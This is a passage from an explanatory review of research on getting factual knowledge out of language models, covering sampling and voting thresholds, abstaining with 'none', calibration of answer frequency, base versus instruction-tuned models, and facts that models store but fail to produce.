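The system scored 0.6218 with 8 samples per subject, 0.6292 with 24 and 0.6604 with 64. The run with 64 samples also used a new line for companies, so some of the last gain may come from the wording. Going from 8 to 24 samples involved no such change and raised the score by 0.0074.

More samples mainly help with answers close to the threshold. If the model names a city 40% of the time, the observed share typically differs from 40% by about 17 percentage points with 8 samples, 6 with 64 and 3 with 256. This fits the results by relation. Doubling the samples from 64 to 128 did not improve numeric answers, which only require finding the largest group. Relations whose answers are sets kept improving up to 128 samples, and companies up to 256.

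The samples also have to differ from one another. Khalil and Mourad sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. A value of 1 keeps the model's own probabilities, and lower values favor the most likely tokens. Varying the temperature between 0.3 and 1.3 made no clear difference once they had refitted the thresholds. At very low temperatures, all 64 samples were nearly identical, so counting them was no better than reading a single completion.

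### Why long answer sets are hard

An award can have hundreds of winners, and each sampled list names only some of them, so a real winner may appear in just 3 of 64 lists, no more often than an invented one. Different spellings of a name split the count further, so the system merges entries like "Robert Caro" and "Robert A. Caro".

Singhania, Razniewski and Weikum (2023), in *Extracting Multi-valued Relations from Language Models*, had the same problem with BERT. They took seven relations that often have several correct objects, such as the languages a person speaks, and ranked up to 500 candidate words for each subject. They tried several rules for where to cut the list. The best rule kept a fixed number of candidates per relation and scored 49.5%. A perfect cut for each subject would have scored 61.3%, which means much of the loss came from the ranking itself. Of the valid objects, 26.9%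 ranked below the best cut and 27.75% were missing from the candidates.

Using BERT to decide which candidates to keep made the results worse. Prompts like "Italy borders a total of ___ countries" nearly always produced a number above ten, though the true average was below ten. When BERT was prompted to answer "yes" or "no" for each candidate, it gave "yes" the higher probability for almost all of them, and the score fell to 8.0%.

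Generating a whole list from left to right creates a further problem. Singhania and colleagues point out that earlier items distort the probabilities of later ones. If a list starts with three computer scientists, a fourth becomes more likely whether or not he won the award. Counting how often each name appears across many independently sampled lists reduces this effect, because the lists start with different names.

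Khalil and Mourad also use yes-or-no questions, but only to recover rare candidates, and with demonstrations. Their prompt contains ten answered questions, five with "yes" and five with "no", such as "Did Marie Curie get the Turing Award? no", followed by a question about the candidate. The system samples eight replies. A name that appeared in at least 2 of the 64 lists goes back into the answer if at least 75% of the replies are "yes". On the training data, a true candidate got a higher share of "yes" replies than a false one 86% of the time, counting ties as half. On the validation data this fell to 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Restoring these names raised the award score by 0.027.

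The check worked far better than BERT's, probably because the balanced demonstrations kept "yes" from becoming the default and because the model was much larger. The check still can't recover a winner who doesn't appear in any of the samples.

### "None" and "I don't know"

Some subjects have no correct answer. For example, Mauritius has no land borders, and a living person has no place of death. In the relations where this happens, about a third of the demonstrations end in "none". The model can then answer "none", and every sample that does so lowers the support for all names. The result can also be empty because the samples disagree, so a blank may mean either that there is no such object or that the evidence is too weak. Both cases are scored the same way, but a person reading the database might want to know which it is.

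With the "none" lines and the fitted thresholds, the system's decisions to leave an answer blank scored an F1 of 0.773. The remaining mistakes included some that no threshold can remove, where the model consistently named a city of death for someone still alive. Khalil and Mourad therefore added a separate prompt with ten lines of the form "As of 1 July 2026, X is alive" or "dead". If all 16 samples are "alive", the system leaves the city blank. Whether someone is alive is much more widely reported than where they died, so the model is more likely to have learned it. This check added 0.030 to the score for places of death and raised the F1 for blank answers to 0.798.

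At that point the system left blank 89.2% of the subjects that should have been blank, but 27.8% of its blanks should have had an answer. For places of death, precision was 0.900 and recall 0.630, so most of the remaining errors were missing cities rather than wrong ones.

Teaching a model by example to say "I don't know" is different, because the right reply depends on what the model has stored. A LessWrong user had claimed that GPT-3 could tell sensible questions from nonsense if the prompt told it to answer nonsense with "yo be real". Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that it was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones instead. He added "I don't know" as a third option for sensible questions GPT-3 couldn't answer, and gave one example of each kind of reply.

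GPT-3 replied "Yo be real" to a question about the name of the prophet Amos's pet lobster. But it gave the same reply when asked whether there are as many muses as planets in the solar system, a sensible question with an easy answer. It replied "I don't know" when asked whether Charlemagne ever smoked tobacco, whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. One of its two wrong answers was that Buffalo would see a solar eclipse on April 7, 2024, the day before the actual eclipse.

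Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to tell the three kinds of question apart better than chance but not reliably, and he noted that his sample was very small. Two of his three demonstrations were refusals, so the bias toward frequent labels that Zhao and colleagues measured may have increased the number of refusals. When he ran some of the questions with the original prompt, which did not offer "I don't know", GPT-3 gave wrong answers to the ones it had declined. So some refusals replaced errors, even on questions most people would find easy.

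Veseli, Razniewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Knowledge Base Completion Potential of GPT*, tested the idea on more data, with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. Four of their eight demonstrations used facts the model had failed to produce, with "Don't know" as the answer. They measured how many subjects the model could cover while keeping 90% of its answers correct. Coverage rose from 11% to 18% for software developers but fell from 47% to 4% for the languages people speak. Demonstrations of "none" are safer because they state facts about the world, which the training text may contain, whereas no document records which facts a particular model has failed to learn.

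### Does frequency measure confidence?

Agreement among samples is more useful if it matches accuracy, so that an answer given by 70% of samples has a 70% chance of being right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), from Anthropic, reported that larger models come close to this on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in a suitable format. For open questions, its researchers had the model propose an answer and then judge the probability that it was true, with encouraging results. They also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. These predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there.

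Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether the frequency of a model's most common answer matches how often that answer is correct. They gave models five demonstrations, drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, and grouped the samples by meaning, usually with the help of another language model. They used the share of samples in the largest group as the model's confidence. The tests covered two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When base models answered directly, in a phrase or a sentence, their confidence closely matched their accuracy in nearly all tests. Small base models were about as well calibrated as large ones, though they got fewer answers right. Some kinds of later training made calibration worse.

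Their explanation starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual text. Suppose a model gives its favorite answer 70% on a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Counting everything else as one alternative, its average loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to

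$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

Training should find such an easy improvement. But to make it, the model has to adjust its first token, so its internal state must already indicate how likely each answer is before it writes anything. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but not when the problem takes several steps to work out. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind exists. They assume that training finds these improvements, and support this assumption with partial proofs and the experiments.

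The theory correctly predicted that base models would be less well calibrated when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics problems. On the school-level problems, the most frequent answer was almost always right but often won by a small margin, so its frequency understated the model's reliability. *REAP*, another system for building a knowledge base, has its model reason about each relation but leaves out voting, citing the extra computation and the risk that confident, incorrect chains of reasoning can dominate the vote. That risk is overconfidence, whereas the school-level results show underconfidence, so the reliability of frequency after reasoning needs to be checked for each task.

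Applying the result for direct answers to a system like Khalil and Mourad's also requires care. If two single-token answers have probabilities of 80% and 20%, sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces the likelier one about 88% of the time. A fitted threshold accounts for this shift, but the raw share of samples no longer matches the model's own confidence. Calibration is also averaged over a set of questions, so a model that is overconfident about places of death and underconfident about borders can look well calibrated on a mixture of the two.

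How often an answer appears is least reliable where common text is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions, because its questions are not a typical sample of the training text. A prompt's opening can cause the same problem. In the invented Canberra example, the forum header made "Sydney" the more likely answer, so drawing a thousand samples instead of ten would only make "Sydney" more certain to win the vote.

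## Base models compared with instruction-tuned models

Khalil and Mourad built their sampling system on a base model because the instruction-tuned version of the same model produced fewer correct facts. The prompt format can cause such a gap. People usually query a tuned model through a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the user's message and the model's reply, so the prompt looks little like the documents from which the model learned most facts. Tuning also changes the weights, which could make the model less likely to produce a fact under any prompt. To separate these causes, an experimenter has to give both versions the same prompt and also test the tuned version in the chat format it was trained for.

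### The same questions for both versions

Khalil and Mourad did this for four pairs of models, using their probe of 100 areas. The first three columns of figures give the share of areas for which a model's most frequent answer was right. The last column shows how much the full system's score on the official test fell when they replaced the base weights with the tuned ones and changed nothing else.

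| Model | Base, completion | Tuned, completion | Tuned, chat | Cost of tuned weights, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.085 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.085 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.000 |

Under the same completion prompts, Gemma 3 27B scored 30 points lower with the tuned weights than with the base weights, and switching to chat recovered only one point. The weights therefore account for nearly all of the gap on areas in the two Gemma 3 models. For the other two pairs, the gap is between five and eight questions in 100, which could be chance. Gemma 2 27B is as large as Gemma 3 27B, so size doesn't explain why the gap is larger in the Gemma 3 models. The cause is probably something in the way Google tuned them.

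Khalil and Mourad used the same 100 areas to pick each model's best wording and to score it, so the probe figures are a little too high, especially for models whose results varied a lot between wordings.

In the paper's headline comparison, the base version of Gemma 3 27B scores 0.684 and the tuned version 0.568, but the two differ in prompt format and method as well as weights. The tuned model answered through chat, in a separate system designed for it. Each prompt contained six solved examples and a different hint about how to approach the question, such as listing a country's neighbors clockwise. The model then judged every candidate answer with "Yes" or "No", and a fitted formula combined these judgements with how often each answer had appeared. Given this much help, careless prompting is unlikely to explain the low score. The tuned weights alone lower the score by 0.085, so the change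 of format and method accounts for only about 0.03 of the 0.116 gap.

The gap also depends on the kind of fact. It was 0.203 for areas and 0.156 for venue capacities, where the answer has to be a fairly exact number, but 0.012 for land borders. The tuned model scored 0.946 on borders, which left little room for a larger gap.

Khalil and Mourad call the loss an "instruction tax" and attribute it to the weights. Their explanation fits the Gemma 3 models, but, as they acknowledge, four pairs are too few to show what is typical. Base models also do not always beat tuned models from other families. Mistral Small 3.2 24B, a tuned model, scored 0.613 through chat, while the base versions of Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Nemo scored 0.602 and 0.588 in the completion system.

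Other tasks can be more sensitive to the chat format. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), a study of how models use their layers, reports that adding the chat template without changing the prompt's content lowered accuracy on 200 mathematics questions for all six models tested, usually by a substantial amount. The weights were the same in both conditions, so the format alone caused the drop. A low score with the template is therefore ambiguous unless the same model has also been tested without it.

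### The same list for both versions

Wu and colleagues also held the prompt fixed, giving their usual lists and multiple-choice test to 13 pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned model scored lower in 12 pairs. Several tuned models share a base model, so the table lists them together.

| Base model | Base accuracy | Accuracy of tuned versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 0.846 | 0.739 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.741 | 0.712 and 0.664 |
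| Mistral 7B | 0.793 | 0.639 and 0.750 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.832 | 0.835 and 0.817 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.749 | 0.511 |

The two tuned versions of Mistral 7B started from the same weights, yet one lost 15 points and the other only 4. This supports the view that the loss depends on the particular tuning run. Since a base model may have more than one tuned version, researchers should name the one they used in a comparison.

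A bare list is more like a base model's training text than like a chat, so this test may favor base models. Wu and colleagues did not also ask the tuned models the same questions in chat format. The multiple-choice scoring reduces the problem somewhat, but a tuned model may still be worse than its base version at working out which relation the list is about, and the scores would not distinguish that from a missing fact.

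### Lost facts and rare answers

A lower score after tuning may mean that tuning erased facts from the weights, or only that it made the model less likely to produce them. Khalil and Mourad write in one place that the tuned model "forgot" facts and in another that these facts became "extremely rare" in its output. Their data support the second description better.

They base the claim about forgetting on how often the right answer appeared in at least one sample. This rate fell from 0.95 to 0.69 for Gemma 3 27B and from 0.84 to 0.47 for Gemma 3 12B, but by only 0.03 and 0.05 for the other two pairs. They label the 0.69 as the chat result in their table but attribute it to the completion prompt in the text, so it is unclear which format it belongs to.

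But the probe drew only 8 to 12 samples per wording. If a model gives the right area a probability of 5%, ten samples will miss it 60% of the time. So an answer can be missing from the samples even when the model gives it far more probability than a random number would get.

This can happen if tuning makes a model more certain of the answer it already favored. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model gives a wrong area 60% of the time and the right one 40%. Ten samples will almost certainly include the right one. If tuning changes these rates to 95% and 5%, the right area usually won't be among ten samples, although the wrong area was the more likely answer before tuning too.

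However, sharpening can't fully explain the change in Gemma 3. It leaves the most likely answer in place, but the share of areas for which the most frequent answer was right fell from 0.88 to 0.58. Sharpening can't explain the results of Wu and colleagues either, because their multiple-choice test depends only on how a model ranks the candidates. In both cases, tuning must have moved some wrong answers ahead of right ones.

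Even a changed ranking doesn't prove that a fact is gone, because another prompt might restore the old order. Wu and colleagues mostly allow for this, writing that tuning reduces the knowledge that people can extract. They also measured the overlap between the facts that the base and tuned versions of a model got right, which ranged from 56% for Gemma 7B to 93% for one tuned version of Mixtral. They take this to mean that most of what a tuned model knows was already in its base version. That would fit with tuning mainly changing how a model uses what it learned earlier, but it doesn't show what happened to the facts that the tuned model no longer gets right.

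### Single answers and lists of 20

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied the sharpening directly. Their question was whether a model's answers, over many separate calls, occur with the frequencies that the prompt asks for. For example, the prompt might call for A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They measured the mismatch between the target frequencies *P* and the observed ones *Q* as

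$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if the two have no answers in common. A model that always gives A in the example scores ½(0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3.

They made 200 calls for each of five targets, including a fair coin and an even spread over the numbers 1 to 5, and got these average mismatches:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
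| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The base models were not good at this either, and all three did badly on the two most uneven targets with five options, but the tuned versions were worse on average in every family. GPT-4o, which has no public base version for comparison, answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100.

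In a second test, the models had to return a list of 20 draws in a single call. Over ten lists per target, the average mismatch was 0.08 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and 0.06 for the tuned version. The tuned model could therefore write out a suitable set of answers in one list, but couldn't produce them one at a time in separate calls.

When a model writes a list, its earlier entries are in its context, so after several As it can add a B. Separate calls don't include the earlier answers. The prompt also states the target distribution, so describing it is close to copying. A harder test used 100 questions from public-opinion surveys, with prompts that did not give the real distribution. When GPT-4o estimated the whole distribution in one call, it was off by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when Jang and colleagues had it answer as 100 different people and added up the replies.

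The comparison in the table has the usual confound, because the base models received three demonstrations and the tuned ones a plain request in chat format. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by blending the weights. They took the difference between a model's tuned and base weights and added a fraction α of it back to the base:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

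Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 goes beyond the tuned model in the same direction. The prompt and its three demonstrations stayed the same throughout.

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.236 | 0.254 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.198 | 0.291 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

The mismatch grows with the size of the update, so the change in weights causes most of it. For Qwen2.5, the tuned model's mismatch was 0.459 with the base model's prompt and 0.540 in chat, which suggests that the format adds about 0.08. For OLMo 2, whose developers released every stage of its training, the format made almost no difference, and the mismatch rose after each of three rounds of tuning. Further training on ordinary text doesn't seem to have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 trained on much more code did slightly better than the base model.

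Jang and colleagues exclude factual recall from the scope of their findings, since a model should give the same answer every time it is asked for a birth year, for example. But when the model is unsure, identical answers can be misleading. A tuned model may answer 1931 in all 50 samples even if its base version gave 1931 only a small lead over 1913, and anyone who takes this agreement as confidence will be misled. This fits the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that some kinds of later training make the frequency of an answer a worse guide to its accuracy. Methods that count samples are therefore safer on base models, or at least need thresholds fitted separately for each tuned model.

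### What tuned models do better

Instruction-tuned models have advantages that recall scores don't measure. They answer a plain question without demonstrations, and Qin and colleagues found that they are usually less sensitive to prompt layout. For a tester with one question and no time to write examples, these advantages may matter more than a few points of recall.

The difference is larger in tasks with many steps. METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI systems' ability to act on their own, measured how OpenAI's later training changed how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed as agents, programs that let a model issue commands and respond to the results. The GPT-4 base model did poorly in this set-up. An agent has to keep to one command format and one goal over a long exchange, but a base model may continue the transcript with a plausible human mistake or write the computer's reply itself.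 METR did not design its set-up around base models, so a more suitable one might have narrowed the gap. The result is also from early 2024 and concerns an old model, so it is mostly of historical interest.

More recently, *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, every base model except the smallest beat its tuned counterpart when the prompt included one worked example with its reasoning. The study's broader claim that demonstrations help base models is less well supported. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three of the six base models scored lower with demonstrations than without, with Qwen3 8B falling from 97.65% to 92.95%. These results are a reason not to assume that tuned models are better at every calculation, but they provide little evidence about agents and none about factual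 recall.

### Base as a matter of degree

All these comparisons treat "base" and "tuned" as separate conditions, which was accurate for early models. Developers now often add questions with answers, and even worked reasoning, to the last part of pretraining. The model is still trained only to predict the next token, so it remains a base model by the usual definition, but its training data already includes many requests followed by helpful replies.

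*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled test of adding instruction data late in training. The developers ran the final phase of training twice from the same partly trained model, once on natural text alone and once with 7% instruction data mixed in. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school, university and professional subjects, by about 7 points, and gains on several other tests were similar. Gains of this size are enough to change the order of models on public rankings.

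A gain like this could come from new facts in the instruction data or from practice with the form of the questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing dangerous knowledge from training data, included instruction-like text in the last 50 billion or so tokens of training so that its models would be familiar with the kind of task used to evaluate them. If practice explains most of the gain, a base model trained with instruction data may score higher than one trained without it, even though it has stored no more facts.

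*Olmo 3* (2025) compared two versions of a 100-billion-token training stage, and the mix with instruction and reasoning data did better on every measure used for base models. When this data contained chat templates, however, the models kept writing the templates' special markers in their answers, and scores dropped dramatically. Such markers in a supposedly plain base model's completions are therefore good reason to suspect that its training text included chats.

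Test questions can get into the training data too. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a set of open French and English models, some of which were deliberately trained on benchmark test data to study the effect. It reports that ordinary pretraining collections also contain such data, and that filters that select high-quality text probably increase its share. A base model may therefore answer a well-known test question correctly because the answer was in its training data.

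The training data of newer base models may also include a good deal of text written by chat assistants. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) calls OpenAI's older davinci-002 a relatively "clean" base model because outsiders cannot rule out that Llama and Mistral models were trained on other models' output.

If instruction data has already had some effect on a base model, the gap between that model and its tuned version measures only what the later tuning added. Two model families could show the same gap for quite different reasons, which are hard to determine without published training data.

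### Which base models are available

Testers who want a base model in 2026 mostly have to use open weights because closed options are disappearing. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* sets October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of davinci-002 and the smaller babbage-002, so anyone planning a study on the original models should check how long they will remain available.

The choice among open models depends on the question:

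- **Getting many facts out.** The base version of Gemma 3 27B did best in the tests by Khalil and Mourad, within a limit of 32 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 405B is much larger and also has a public base version, but it needs far more hardware.
- **Finding out what tuning does.** OLMo 2 lets an experimenter test the model after each stage. It is also possible to do the tuning oneself. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes experiments that start from Qwen3-14B Base and later tune it on 200,000 known examples, so there is no doubt about what the tuning contained.
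- **Measuring the effect of instruction data in pretraining.** The Index developers released a "Pure" model without the added instruction data and a "Boost" model with it. The 7-point difference comes from separate experimental versions, so it may not be the same for the released pair.
- **Studying how models store facts.** The Gaperon developers published their data and all intermediate versions of their models. They also planted fictional facts in the training text. No model could have learned these anywhere else, and a tester can look up exactly what the text said.

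## Facts a model has stored but does not produce

When Gemma 3 stopped giving correct areas after tuning, ten samples per prompt could not settle whether the facts were gone or only rarely produced. Gwern Branwen described the general problem in 2020, when GPT-3 was new: "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." One prompt that brings out a fact shows that the model has it, but no number of failed prompts shows that it doesn't, because the next one might work. arr.am's *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from the same summer, argues that failure at any task likewise proves only that the prompt didn't work.

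Experiments from 2025 and 2026 support the claim that models do not produce some facts when asked ordinary questions, and suggest how much those questions miss. The claim that a model had stored those facts needs more care, because a model can also arrive at a correct answer it never stored.

### Encoding and recall

To show that a fact is hidden, a tester needs evidence that the model has stored it and evidence that ordinary questions don't bring it out. Calderon and colleagues measured these separately, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. Each model answered every question eight times. If a grader marked *c* answers right and *i* wrong, the question's grade was

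$$g(q) = \frac{c}{c+i}.$$

A model encodes a fact *f* if at least one test in a set *E* gets a grade above one half. It knows the fact if every question in another set *Q* does:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5.$$

Both tests in *E* start with the original passage, typically about 100 words, cut off before the answer. The four questions in *Q* come without the passage. For example, one of the facts is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The questions ask for the club and for the band, in two wordings each.

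The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall 25 to 33% when they had to answer at once. (Another passage of the paper gives 26 to 34%.) When they could write out intermediate steps before answering ("thinking"), they still failed to recall 11 to 12%. Missing facts are a bigger problem in smaller models. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model failed to encode 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter one failed to encode 23%.

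Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions. A model encodes a fact if it passes either of two tests, but knows it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model got each question right for 92% of facts, and its errors were independent, it would know only 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of them. So a model can fail to "know" a third of the facts while answering far fewer than a third of the questions incorrectly.

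The encoding figures may also be a little high. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude answers that a reader could guess from the passage, but they relied mainly on a language model to judge this, and 100 words of text can still contain hints. Replacing the subject with an invented one would show how much those hints help.

Still, the encoding test helps predict which facts a model can recover by thinking. In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but not recalled directly, and only 5 to 20% of those it had not encoded. Some of this difference may arise because models do well on easy facts in every test. But these facts need no chain of deductions, so it is plausible that thinking mostly helps a model reach what it has already stored.

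All 13 models had received further training after the base stage. A base model may well be better at completing the passage, which is what it was trained to do, and worse at answering the bare questions. The percentages therefore don't apply to base models, but the distinction between storing a fact and producing it still does. Someone prompting a base model should try an opening close to the text in which the fact probably appeared before concluding that the model lacks it.

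### Rare facts and reversed questions

Calderon and colleagues used page views to compare the most popular fifth of their Wikipedia pages with the least popular fifth. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro without thinking:

| | Popular pages | Rarely viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled | 84.6% | 63.3% |

The gap in recall is about four times the gap in encoding. If this model were asked about minor medieval bishops, most of its failures would probably come from not recalling facts it has stored, though a tester would probably blame missing facts. Missing facts might explain most of a small model's failures, since the encoding gap was much larger for Gemma 3 4B.

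Experiments by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li in 2023 suggest why rare facts might be hard to recall. They trained language models on biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared in only one wording, a model could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. Models trained on several rewordings of each biography could answer such questions. Web pages describe a famous person in thousands of ways and a minor bishop in perhaps two or three, so the same effect could explain the pattern in the table. However, the biographies were artificial, and page views only roughly indicate how many wordings a model was trained on.

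The direction of the training text also matters. Berglund and colleagues (2024) gave the name "reversal curse" to the finding that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't say what B is. Next-token training makes this unsurprising. The sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict "Boardwalk" after "Oasis". It does nothing direct to make "Oasis" more likely after "Boardwalk". In principle, a model could get from one to the other by Bayes' rule,

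$$p(\text{Oasis} \mid \text{Boardwalk}) \propto p(\text{Boardwalk} \mid \text{Oasis})\; p(\text{Oasis}),$$

but it would have to weigh up every band it has learned about, and nothing in training forces it to do that for each club.

In the strongest models, the reversal curse now looks more like a partial limitation. Without thinking, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts when asked in the direction of the source text and 74% when asked in reverse. Thinking cut the gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without reversing it made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Earlier work on base models would suggest much more sensitivity to wording, but the models tested here were tuned and answered complete questions.

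Calderon and colleagues also turned the questions into multiple choice. In this format, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. The researchers conclude that the models store the association in both directions and fail only to recall it. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from each band and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, using only the forward direction.

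A tester can use the same method to find out which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The tester writes "played their first gig at" after each of several band names and checks which name gives "the Boardwalk" the highest probability as the next words. This works only if the right band is among the names tried.

### Answers missing from a thousand samples

When greedy decoding misses a fact, drawing more samples often fails to produce it too. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For 56% of the questions, every sampled answer was wrong.

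They then looked for the answers inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations after a question and a candidate answer and estimates whether the answer is right. The probe learned from other questions, so it couldn't pick up the tested facts in training. To compare it with the model's output probabilities, they counted how often each method *S* ranks a right answer *a* above a wrong one *ã*:

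$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a, \tilde a) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all such pairs}}.$$

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
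| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The output probabilities rank the right answer higher in three of these pairs, and the probe does so in all eight. Across all the questions, the probe's average score was 40% higher than that of the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

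"Volvo Buses" never appeared in the 1,000 samples, so Gekhman and colleagues added it by hand, as they did whenever the reference answer was missing. In 9% of questions, no sample was correct, but the probe ranked the added answer above every wrong one. The share was 7.2% when they also required that the model's output probability for the answer be below 1%.

The ranking came from a probe that people trained with correct answers, so the result doesn't show that the model's own first choice never came out. Nobody knows whether any prompt would have brought out the same information. The added answer was also compared only with the model's wrong guesses, and a real record label might rank above those for reasons unrelated to the question. Inserting the correct answer to a different question about record labels would show how often that happens. The result is good evidence that the model stores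 information that sampling misses, but the 9% shouldn't be read as an exact measure of it.

A model may have stored a fact even if the answer never appears in a thousand samples, because the answer could still have a small probability. If that probability is *p*, the chance of missing the answer in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% after 128 misses and 0.3% after 1,000.

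### Supplying the first token

A model can fail to produce a fact it has stored because it starts its answer with the wrong token. Once it has written "BMW", it is unlikely to finish with "Volvo Buses", even if it could have completed that name when given the first token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested how often this happens by putting the first token of the correct answer at the start of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The equivalent for a base model is a prompt that ends with the first token of the answer.

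The tests covered 16 instruction-tuned models with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three English sets of factual questions. Where the answer had at least two tokens, the cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, and 40 to 50% for all but the three least accurate models. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the cue corrected didn't shrink. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the gain doesn't come merely from starting the reply.

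The cue gives away part of the answer, so a model may answer correctly without having stored the fact. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics can still guess Paris when told that it starts with "P". The cue fixed about two-thirds of errors when the right first token was already the model's second to fifth choice. It also fixed some errors when that token ranked below the top thousand, and those answers may be guesses based on the letters.

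Sok and colleagues designed a control for this and ran it on the questions where the right start was not among the model's likely first tokens. They paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a city, and for which the model gave the right start and the other question's start similar probabilities. They then tested each question with both starts. If a cue only supplies information, a model asked about the Olympics should continue "P" and the "L" of "London" with equal confidence. Every token is the correct start for one question and the wrong start for another, so a token that always has a predictable continuation can't bias the comparison.

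| Model | Answer changed by correct start | Answer changed by wrong start | More confident after correct start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

The models followed the wrong start about as readily as the right one, so a changed answer is not evidence that the model had stored the fact. But they continued the right start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

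To estimate roughly how many answers a model has stored, suppose it always favors the right start when it has stored the answer and otherwise favors each start half the time. If it favored the right start on 60% of questions, it would have stored 20% of the answers, and at 66.7% it would have stored about 33%. Real models won't follow this pattern exactly, and these questions include some that the models had answered correctly without a cue. Even so, the control supports the view that the cue brings out some stored answers and helps the model guess others.

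Cueing can't be used to find answers, because the tester has to know the answer to supply its first token. Sok and colleagues instead tried 36 possible first characters on Llama 3.1 8B and used the model's own scores to choose among the resulting answers. One of the candidates was right for two-thirds of the questions, but the model usually gave its original wrong start a higher score, and accuracy rose only slightly.

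### Training a model to recall more

nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argued that prompting is a poor measure of ability, because a base model also has to reproduce the mistakes a given writer would make. The essay, which its author no longer fully endorses, recommended training the model on the task instead, so that right answers directly reduce its loss. The usual objection is that this training could teach the model something new. When the task is recalling facts, a tester can meet this objection by testing only facts that the training questions left out.

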